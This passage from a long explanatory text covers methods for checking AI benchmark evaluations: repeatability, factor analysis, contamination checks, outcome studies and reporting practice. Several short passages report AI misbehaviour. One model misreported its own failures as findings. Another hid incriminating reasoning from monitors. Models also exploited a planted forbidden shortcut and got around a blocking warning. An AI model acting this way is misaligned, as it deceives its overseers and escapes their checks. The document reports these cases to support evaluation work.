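If the reviewers made independent mistakes, equally often in both directions, each would be wrong on about 14% of such questions. Correcting for this would hardly change the first figure, which would become 55%, because the mistakes mostly cancel out near 50%. But the 16.0% would fall to about 3%. The real error is probably much smaller, because a statistical test is easier to spot in a paper than most of what the reviewers were looking for.

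### Repeatability

The easiest way to test an evaluation method is to check that it gives the same result twice, preferably when different people use it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of their rankings with HELM's. The two projects shared three models and 14 benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten of those benchmarks but only 0.25 on the other four, which score free-form answers by exact match. HELM's prompts included worked examples and the new ones didn't, which probably changed the format of the answers. The team dropped those four benchmarks.

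This check is coarse because it uses only three models. A rank correlation between two orderings of three models can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, and swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.5. An average of 0.74 is about what ten benchmarks would give if five had the same order and five had one such swap. The four poor results were more useful because they exposed a dependence on the prompt that the team could then address.

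An evaluation method whose results vary from run to run can't reliably distinguish between models of similar quality. But consistency alone doesn't show that a method is valid. Some model judges gave nearly identical scores on every run, yet their scores correlated only weakly with human ratings.

Poor repeatability also limits how well a method can agree with anything else. If ρ is the correlation between two quantities, and *r*<sub>*x*</sub> and *r*<sub>*y*</sub> are the correlations between repeated measurements of each, an evaluator can expect to observe a correlation of about

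ρ√(*r*<sub>*x*</sub>*r*<sub>*y*</sub>).

Two bias tests with repeat correlations of 0.5 and 0.6 would correlate at only about 0.55 even if they measured exactly the same thing.

### Known-answer tests

Evaluators can get stronger evidence by planting a fault and checking whether the method finds it. In the benchmark with the baker's problem, they could change 20 correct answers in the key and count how many the auditors catch. They would also need items without faults, to count false alarms. LeakScale uses the same principle when it teaches models secret links.

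Auditors who find all 20 planted errors could still miss up to about 14% of such errors. Evaluators should also plant faults of different sizes, since a detector that recognises a test set when the training data contains 100 copies may miss a single copy.

METR used a known-answer test on human reviewers in its study of SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three software projects judged 296 patches by AI agents and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers weren't told who had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, and METR used this rate as its baseline for adjusting scores. On average, though, they rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to being ready to merge, so many of the rejections were probably over small points.

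With 47 patches, that baseline has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the baseline were at either end of its 95% confidence interval, an adjusted score of 50% would become 42% or 62%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

The correct answers were also less certain than they seemed. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. A project's standards can change after it merges a patch, so some rejections may have been right by current standards.

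Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. For example, the transcript scanners found leaked solutions more easily when agents had instructions to reveal them.

### Agreement with similar measures and independence from others

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a validity test that doesn't require known answers. Researchers measure several traits, each with several methods. Measures of the same trait should correlate strongly even when the methods differ (convergent validity), and more strongly than measures of different traits that share a method (discriminant validity). For instance, a sentence-pair test of gender bias should agree more with a question-answering test of gender bias than with a sentence-pair test of racial bias. If it doesn't, the scores depend more on the method than on the bias.

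Desai and colleagues adapted this test to benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what they were meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal, and calculated how similarly each pair ranked the models. They excluded the four benchmarks that were sensitive to format and another four on which the models barely differed, leaving 48.

The gender and race versions of one bias benchmark ranked the models more similarly than the gender versions of two different benchmarks did, which is the opposite of what should happen. Results on one bias benchmark are therefore weak evidence about how a model would do on another, even for the same group of people.

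The scoring format mattered too. The team used a regression to predict how similar two benchmarks' rankings would be, based on whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format. With three formats (multiple choice, free response scored by exact match, and free response scored by a model judge), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When formats were divided only by whether a model judge did the scoring, the coefficient was 0.526 for format and slightly negative for concept. Judges may not be the whole cause, since benchmark makers tend to use them for particular kinds of task, such as deciding whether a reply is a refusal.

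Reasoning and knowledge were hard to tell apart. For each pair of benchmarks, the team predicted held-out answers by giving each model either one ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. Separate abilities raised the AUROC by an average of 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore improved the predictions no more than separating two reasoning benchmarks did.

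Refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) were clearly distinct. Estimating a separate ability for each benchmark in a pair raised the AUROC by 0.062 when the pair had one benchmark of each kind, compared with 0.021 for two refusal benchmarks and 0.010 for two over-refusal benchmarks. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which a developer would miss by reporting only refusals of harmful requests.

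The team also tested whether individual benchmarks fitted a different concept better. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This makes sense because a model has to notice when the text doesn't answer the question, and a model that reasons poorly may name somebody without being prejudiced. The result doesn't cover BBQ's separate bias score, but Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in commercial model releases.

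Another example is DecodingTrust-Fair, in which a model uses a person's race, gender, age, education and other details to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The model loses points if its predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of real income inequality may therefore score worse, and scores on the benchmark correlated more strongly with knowledge than with bias.

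However, correlations across models can mislead. Newer models tend to reason better and have usually had more training against bias, so the scores could rise together even if BBQ accuracy measured bias perfectly. The team acknowledges that the analysis doesn't remove the effect of general ability, although the main findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

A weak correlation between measures doesn't always mean that one of them is bad. Doctors calculate a newborn baby's Apgar score by adding up scores for five signs, including pulse and breathing. The total can be useful even if the signs don't correlate with one another. Safety may likewise consist of several separate properties, in which case a model could do well on one safety benchmark and badly on another without either benchmark being wrong.

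Evaluators can apply the same reasoning to their other checks. If two contamination detectors both use token probabilities, both may wrongly flag text that is easy to predict. Agreement between a corpus search and a completion test is better evidence, because the two methods are less likely to fail for the same reason.

### Factor models and model size

Factor analysis is a way of looking for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations between many scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, starts from the standard equation

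**x** = **Lf** + **e**.

Here **x** is the list of a model's benchmark scores, **f** is the list of its values on the hidden factors, which represent its capabilities, and **L** is a table of loadings, the weights that connect each factor to each benchmark. Each score is a weighted sum of the factor values plus an error **e** specific to that benchmark. If there is only one factor and all the variables have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72.

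One factor often explains most of the variation in benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, in which a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Such a factor may not reflect general intelligence, though it is easy to interpret it that way.

But the factor could also reflect model size. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Similarly, suppose two benchmarks each correlate at 0.7 with the logarithm of the parameter count and have nothing else in common. They will still correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and a factor analysis will find a common factor.

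Kearns's structured capabilities model deals with this by including size:

**f** = **w** log *n* + **u**
**x′** = **Lf** + **e**,

where *n* is the number of parameters, **w** is how strongly each capability depends on size, and **u** is the part of the capabilities that size doesn't explain. The scores are transformed because they usually rise along an S-shaped curve as models grow. Apart from scaling constants, the transformed score is

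*x*′ = log((*x* − *c*)/(1 − *x*)),

where *c* is the score from guessing. On yes-or-no questions, 75% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.39.

Kearns fitted several models to the results of 4,395 language models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. In the ordinary factor model, one factor explained 72% of the subtasks' shared variance, and it correlated with model size (*R*² = 0.47). In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for model size.

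The results don't fully support that conclusion. When Kearns transformed the scores but left size out, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as with size included. This suggests that the transformation itself had broken up the dominant factor. Size also explained less than half of the variation in the original factor. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. The remaining correlation may partly reflect the amount and quality of training data, which the number of parameters doesn't capture.

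Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict results on a new subtask. Kearns left out one subtask, estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, and used the lower 80% of scores on the omitted subtask to learn how those scores depended on the capabilities, then predicted the top 20%. Kearns compared these predictions with those from model size alone and from an earlier method based on principal components, which summarise scores without allowing for errors specific to each benchmark.

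| Prediction based on | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Principal components | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model had a lower error than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but Kearns found that the difference in average error was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). That test doesn't account for both methods having predicted the same subtasks. A paired comparison is more sensitive, but it still gives a *p*-value of about 0.18. About 70% of the structured model's average advantage comes from a single subtask, Temporal sequences.

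Model size alone did worse than both other methods on every subtask. This is good evidence that benchmark scores contain information about ability beyond the number of parameters, and it counts against treating the general factor as just size.

The sample of 4,395 models also contains less information than 4,395 independent models would, because many models on such leaderboards are variants of one another. In an earlier study of the same leaderboard, Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant ones, while Kearns kept every model with complete results. Factor analysis also cannot determine what a factor represents, so someone has to look at the subtasks with high loadings and decide whether "reasoning" is a fair name for what they share.

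### Outcomes outside the test

People usually care about a benchmark score because they expect it to predict something else, such as whether a model's code will be usable. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after adjustment for the maintainers' own inconsistency. Some of the rejected patches broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

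METR's results are strong evidence against reading a score of 60% as "solves 60% of real issues". They don't show that the benchmark is useless for comparing models, nor does METR claim this. The evidence on progress over time is weak. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

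Part of the gap comes from how the agents were run, not from the benchmark's tests. The agents got one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could also fix many of the quality problems.

Outcome studies take time, so their results may arrive after people have switched to other models and benchmarks. The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. In February 2026, about two weeks before METR published, OpenAI announced that it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified.

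Epoch AI compared models' scores on its benchmark index with their performance on work that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. People graded each result against a rubric of what Epoch expects from an employee. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met this standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied at the top of the index.

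A model that scores 65% on a rubric may be unable to do 65% of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 65%, but every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An employee who did that would have to redo the analysis, however many other rubric items they had met.

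Two models can score almost the same on an index because their strengths balance out. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering version of the index, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. GPT-6 Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics version. An organisation whose work resembles only one of these subjects could therefore find a clear difference between models with almost equal overall scores.

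The 17-point gap is therefore good evidence that a tie on the index doesn't guarantee equal performance at a particular job, but much weaker evidence about how well the index predicts performance at work in general. The tasks came from one organisation, and Hong and colleagues had made the set harder by removing a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do. Six models are also too few to estimate a correlation well. An observed correlation of 0.8 between the index and the work scores would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.98.

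### The regress argument

All these kinds of evidence depend on further measurements. Evaluators may check a contamination detector with a model judge, the judge with human labels, and the human raters with patches that other people once accepted. Desai and colleagues point out that few benchmarks, if any, have been properly validated, so developers can only compare a new benchmark with others that may be invalid themselves. According to the regress argument, this chain has no end, so we can't know whether any evaluation method works.

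Evaluators can avoid validating each check with another check by planting faults themselves. If they put a wrong answer into the answer key, they already know it is wrong. But to apply the result to natural faults, they need evidence that natural and planted faults are equally hard to find.

Another reply is that fallible methods can check one another if their errors are independent. Suppose methods A, B and C each decide whether an item is faulty, do better than guessing, and are equally accurate on faulty and sound items. If *a*<sub>AB</sub> is the share of items on which A and B agree, and similarly for the other pairs, A's accuracy is

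½ + ½√((2*a*<sub>AB</sub> − 1)(2*a*<sub>AC</sub> − 1)/(2*a*<sub>BC</sub> − 1)).

If A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 70%, and B and C on 65%, then A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 75%. We can calculate this without knowing which items are faulty.

But the result can be badly wrong if two of the methods share errors. Suppose B and C are model judges with similar training, and they agree on 85% of items instead of 65% because they make many of the same mistakes, even though their true accuracy hasn't changed.

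| Method | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if B and C share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 76% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| C | 75% | 75% | 88% |

Shared errors can make the best method look like the worst. Evaluators can't detect this from agreement rates alone, so they need some other reason to believe that the methods' errors are independent. Using different types of method helps. Desai and colleagues' finding about scoring formats suggests that similar methods often share errors.

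A third reply is to appeal to outcomes. If a company wants code that maintainers will merge, the maintainer's decision is itself the result it cares about. This works when there is a clear outcome and someone records it reliably. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of patches that had already been merged, so even this outcome depended partly on the reviewer. Outcomes also depend on things other than the model, such as whether it gets a second attempt. For rare but serious harms, nobody would want to wait for enough cases to occur.

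Evaluators can still ask how wrong a reference would have to be to overturn their conclusion. METR's figures imply that the models averaged about 58% on the benchmark's tests and that maintainers accepted about 23% of their patches. Maintainers accepted 68% of good human patches, and dividing 23% by this baseline gives about 33%, hence the 24-point gap. At the lower end of the baseline's confidence interval, the gap would still be about 16 points. It would disappear only if the baseline were about 39%, far below the 68% METR observed. So although maintainers are fallible, random error in the baseline is very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

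The regress argument is more troubling when there is no known answer and no outcome to wait for. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's essays for and against gun control are equally persuasive and fair. They can add an insult to one essay and check that the judge notices, but they can't write a pair that everyone would accept as perfectly balanced. They have to rely on agreement among raters, who may share their country's political assumptions, and among model judges that learned from much of the same text.

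## Running the checks together and reporting the result

An evaluator who runs several checks on one benchmark has to decide how to combine them. In an invented example, a model answers 400 of 500 items correctly. Auditors find 50 broken items, and the grader had marked the model's answers to 20 of them correct. A contamination detector then flags 90 of the remaining 450 items, and the model got 86 of those 90 right.

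| Stage | Items | Marked correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 500 | 400 | 80.0% |
| Without the broken items | 450 | 380 | 84.4% |
| Without the flagged items too | 360 | 294 | 81.7% |

The last score has a margin of error of about 4 points (1.96 × √(0.817 × 0.183/360)).

The two corrections move the score in opposite directions. The broken items were 10% of the benchmark and the model scored 40% on them, so removing them raised the score by 4.4 points. The flagged items were 20% of what was left and the model scored 95.6% on them, so removing them lowered the score by 2.8 points. A reader who saw only the original 80% and the final 81.7% might think the benchmark had few problems, although the evaluator had removed 28% of it.

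The 81.7% is the model's score on the 360 items that passed both checks. It is not an estimate of what the model would have scored without contamination, since the flagged items may have been easier.

The margin of 4 points is calculated as if those items were a random sample of possible questions. If the claim is only about these 360 items, the choice of items adds no uncertainty, and only the variation between runs remains. Using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, CAISI found that statistical models that also estimate the difficulty of each item often measure the uncertainty more precisely. None of these margins include mistakes by the auditors or the detector.

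### Fixing the rules beforehand

If both checks cover all 500 items and follow fixed rules, their order can't change the final score, because the same 360 items remain. But the order changes how much each check seems to matter. Suppose the detector would also have flagged 10 of the broken items, all marked correct because the model had memorised the faulty key. If the evaluator runs the detector first, it flags 100 items, 96 of them marked correct, and the score falls to 304 of 400, or 76%. The audit then raises it to 81.7%. Contamination seems to account for 4.0 points instead of 2.8, and the broken items for 5.7 instead of 4.4.

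An evaluator who chooses the order of the checks after seeing the results can also stop at whichever check gives the score they want. They could report the 84.4% after the audit if they wanted a high score, or the 76% after the contamination check if they wanted a low one, and either figure would be arithmetically correct.

Evaluators have similar freedom in choosing the flagging threshold. At a stricter threshold, the detector might flag only 40 of the 450 sound items, all answered correctly, which leaves 340 correct out of 410 (82.9%). At a looser one, it might flag 150, including 138 answered correctly, which leaves 242 out of 300 (80.7%). A competitor that scores 82% at every threshold would rank below the model in the first case and above it in the second. Evaluators should write down the order and the threshold before they see any scores, and also report the results at other thresholds.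 If they compare several models, they should remove the same items for all of them.

The rules also have to cover refusals. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that could pass a request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, most evaluators used a connection on which the same safeguards refused the request instead. Evaluators could count the refusal as a failure or send the question to Opus 4.8. Some wanted to measure Fable 5 alone, and others what a customer would get. In the invented example, if 20 of the 66 failures on the last 360 items were refusals, leaving them out would raise the score from 81.7% to 86.5%.

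### FreeEval: the checks in one program

FreeEval, a 2024 toolkit by Yu and colleagues, was an early attempt to combine several checks in one program. Yu and colleagues compared it with seven other toolkits, including HELM, and listed only FreeEval as having contamination detection.

FreeEval is built from steps, datasets and configs. A step is one operation, such as scoring a benchmark or running a contamination detector. It loads what it needs, runs, reads the outputs and saves the results. A dataset loads the items and turns them into prompts. A config is a file that lists the steps and all their settings. The program runs the steps in order, and each step can use the intermediate results of earlier ones. It also saves every request and reply, so an evaluator can resume an interrupted run without paying for the same answers twice.

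FreeEval's published example config scores LLaMA-2 70B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and then runs Min-K% Prob, a contamination detector based on a text's least likely tokens. For human evaluation, FreeEval has a web interface where people score single outputs or choose between two. Evaluators can use these ratings to test a model used as a judge, and other modules measure the judge's position and length bias. The bias modules don't cover social bias in the tested model.

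A config file could also serve as the written plan for the invented example, since it records the order of the checks and their settings. But the evaluator would still have to decide what to do with the flagged items. The published example has a scoring step and a detection step, but no step that rescores the model on the unflagged items.

Yu and colleagues showed that FreeEval is fast. On one graphics processor, it ran HellaSwag in 0.36 hours, compared with 1.08 hours for EleutherAI's harness and 1.72 for another toolkit, OpenCompass. The gain came from sending many requests at once, without which FreeEval was slower than EleutherAI's harness on two of the three benchmarks they timed. They did not test whether the contamination detector was accurate, or whether evaluators reached better conclusions when they had all the checks in one place. In later tests, Min-K% Prob did only slightly better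 than guessing, so evaluators may learn little from it even though FreeEval makes it easy to run.

### LLMEval-Fair: private questions and a tested judge

In *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent contamination instead of looking for it afterwards. They collected 78,009 questions from Chinese university exams, and two reviewers checked each one. A language model then expanded the collection to 228,604 questions, for example by turning a question with four options into four true-or-false questions. For each run, the system draws 1,000 questions, about 100 from each of ten disciplines, and sends them to the model being tested without the answers. GPT-4o grades the replies from 0 to 3 using a reference answer.

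Zhang and colleagues describe their judge, GPT-4o, as having 90% agreement with human experts. The figure is a Cohen's kappa of about 0.90, averaged over 13 models, which is a stricter standard than 90% matching verdicts. This is strong evidence for GPT-4o on these questions, but not for other judges, since Doubao and Gemini averaged between 0.40 and 0.50 in the same test. GPT-4o's kappa also varied from 0.68 to 0.99 depending on which model's answers it was grading, so its errors may not affect all models equally.

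The evidence for the ranking is weaker. Five models came out in the same order in three samples of 1,000 questions, one of 2,000 and one of 4,000, but their average scores were at least 2.6 points apart. On the full leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro has 91.07 and its "thinking" version 91.00. A sample of 1,000 questions gives a standard error of up to 0.9 points, so this 0.07-point gap does not show which is better. Zhang and colleagues also express every score as a percentage of the top model's. They justify using that model as the reference partly by its zero variance between samples, but the variance is zero only because a model's score relative to itself is always 100.

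They tested for exposure by having six models fill in missing parts of 1,000 questions. DeepSeek-V3 completed 136 questions from C-Eval, a public benchmark of Chinese exam questions, and 80 from the private bank. But o3-mini completed more from the private bank (75) than from C-Eval (45). Either models can complete some exam questions they have never seen, or some of the exams in the private bank were already on the web. In both cases, the number of public benchmark questions a model completes can't be treated as the number it has memorised.

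LLMEval-Fair leaves out human preferences, social bias and every language except Chinese. It has also lost its main protection against contamination, because Zhang and colleagues have published the whole question bank so that others can reproduce their work. A public body may find it easier to keep questions secret for years. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme at NIST, the US standards agency, that tests models on data they have not been exposed to, starting with models that process images and text.

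### A table or a single score

Suppose the evaluator in the invented example also compares the new model with an older one, using human votes and a bias probe with matched prompts. The evaluator could publish the three results separately or combine them in a weighted average.

| | New model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 360 items | 82% | 75% |
| Share of human votes | 38% | 62% |
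| Matched prompts with equally good advice | 96% | 90% |
| Combined, with weights of 60%, 20% and 20% | 76.0 | 75.4 |
| Combined, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 71.6 | 74.1 |

The winner depends on whether accuracy counts for 60% or 50%, and we can't tell from the data which weight is right. A reader who sees only the 76.0 also can't tell that people disliked the new model's answers. Worse, in an average, a strength can offset a failure that nobody should accept, such as dangerous medical advice to one group of users.

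A company that can buy only one model has to weigh the results against each other, and a published formula is easier to challenge than a private judgement. Official evaluators also combine results. In a pilot programme, NIST (2025) used people's annotations and questionnaire answers as inputs to a single index called CoRIx. A sensible compromise is to set a minimum for each result that matters by itself, use weights only to choose among the models that meet every minimum, and publish the separate results along with the ranking under other weights.

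Readers also need to be able to trace a combined score back to its parts. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose recording five levels for every score: the family of benchmarks, any composite index it belongs to, the benchmark, the part of the benchmark and the metric. Their example is the statement that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, which refers to its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family, as reported in an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

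### When accuracy and ratings disagree

The new model in the example is more accurate, yet people prefer the older one. The evaluator should first check the measurements for mistakes, such as always showing the new model's answer on the same side. If the conflict remains, raters can compare the two models' answers to items with known correct answers. The evaluator can then split the votes by which model answered correctly.

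| Correct answer from | Pairs | New model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 140 | 42 (30%) |
| The new model only | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| The older model only | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Neither model | 20 | 8 (40%) |

When only one answer was correct, the raters usually chose it. Most of the new model's losses came from pairs where both answers were correct, so people apparently disliked something other than its accuracy. Reading some of those 140 pairs might show that it gives only a number where the older model explains the steps. Both measurements would then be sound, and the evaluator should report that the new model is more often right but less well liked. A company building an invoice-checking tool could reasonably choose the new model, and one building a maths tutor could choose the older one.

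If the raters had preferred the new model in only 12 of the 30 pairs where it alone was right, the ratings would be the more doubtful result. The evaluator should then repeat the comparison with experts who can check the answers. If people prefer the older model on their own prompts but not on these items, the benchmark probably doesn't represent what they use the models for.

### Two system cards as reports

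Developers usually publish their own results in a system card, a long report that accompanies a new model. The table lists some of the checks reported in two system cards from September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Developer | Check | Method | Evidence for the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Effect of answer length | Adjusts scores on health questions for length | Unadjusted scores and average lengths are in the card |
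| OpenAI | Resistance to new attacks | Half of the prompts in fixed tests come from an attacker model not used to generate training data | The separation from training |
| OpenAI | Respect for restrictions | Tests built after training ended | An older model often fails, so the tests can detect failures |
| OpenAI | Misbehaviour in coding work | Judges the model's written reasoning in over 54,000 simulated tasks | Mixed: the model can sometimes evade monitors |
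| Anthropic | Social bias | BBQ | Accuracy appears beside the bias scores |
| Anthropic | Political bias | 1,350 paired requests, graded by a Claude model | GPT-5 graded a sample for the original version |
| Anthropic | Risk assessment | Outside tests by METR | METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's |

Most of this evidence is indirect. Building a test after a model's training has ended ensures that the model did not train on it, but doesn't show how often the grader is wrong.

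OpenAI's length adjustment for HealthBench, a set of health conversations, is a good example of reporting because readers can undo it. It deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.5 averaged 2,313 characters, so its score drops from 58.4 to 56.5. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,764 characters, and its score rises from 55.6 to 57.0. The adjustment reverses their order, but a reader who thinks the longer answers were more useful can go back to the original scores.

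Two results in one card can conflict, as they do in the check on coding work. OpenAI found about 53% fewer serious flags for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which is what the judge reads. If the judge had become half as likely to notice misbehaviour, the flags would have fallen by about as much even if the behaviour hadn't changed.

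Tests of the models' behavior suggest that at least part of the improvement is real. OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in very hard hacking tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs while Astra never did. In simulated office work, Sol tried to get around a warning that blocked its way in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. OpenAI cautions that seeing no attacks in one test doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

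Contamination is harder to compare. Anthropic published its analysis of memorised patches in the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on that card, adds that Anthropic also filtered training images with perceptual hashes, short codes that are similar for similar pictures. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze based on OpenAI's launch figures, reports that Astra's score on a hacking benchmark fell from 100% to 39% when the benchmark was rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The new tasks may also be harder, so we can't attribute the whole 61-point drop to memorisation.

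System cards also change after publication. OpenAI revised Astra's health scores 19 days after release because it had set up the test wrongly. Anthropic first wrote that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, then corrected the card to say that it had also used the public test puzzles. The corrected card gives scores from a semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on. Both companies list dated changes at the front of the card, so anyone who quotes a score should say which version it came from.

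### Official guidance

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the most detailed official guidance of 2026. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. They should define what they want to measure before they start, check model judges against people on a representative sample, report uncertainty, and keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge. The network also regards preregistration as best practice, which means that evaluators write and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they begin work with the model.

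Evaluators who adjust prompts or settings should do so on different items from the ones they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final score. Scoring fewer items increases the margin of error. In the invented example, using only a quarter of the 360 items, or 90, for the final score would double the margin from 4 points to 8. With so few items, it may be better to fix the prompt in advance and not tune at all.

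The network's guidance covers neither the interpretation of results nor tests of how models tend to behave. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, open for comment until March 2026, that includes a section on analysing and reporting results. A second NIST draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for organisations that want to build an assessment from several tests.

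Current practice is far from these standards. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of them, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their results differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether such a difference comes from the prompt, the model version or a mistake.

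### A reporting checklist

A report on a combined evaluation should include:

- the claim that the evaluation is meant to support, and the uses it doesn't cover
- the exact model version, provider, prompts, settings and tools, and how refusals counted
- the plan written before the results, and every later departure from it
- the counts at each stage (400 of 500, 380 of 450, 294 of 360), with a margin of error and what it covers
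- the auditors' verdict on each item, and how they chose which items to review
- the contamination method, its known error rates, the scores at other thresholds and the smallest exposure it could have found
- who the human raters were, what they saw, how far they agreed, and how often the model judge was wrong when checked against them
- the bias tests, with raw counts and abstentions, and the groups and harms they left out
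- how many transcripts people read, how they chose them and what they found
- each result separately, with the weights if there is a combined score, and any conflicts that remain
- who ran and paid for the evaluation, and a dated list of corrections.
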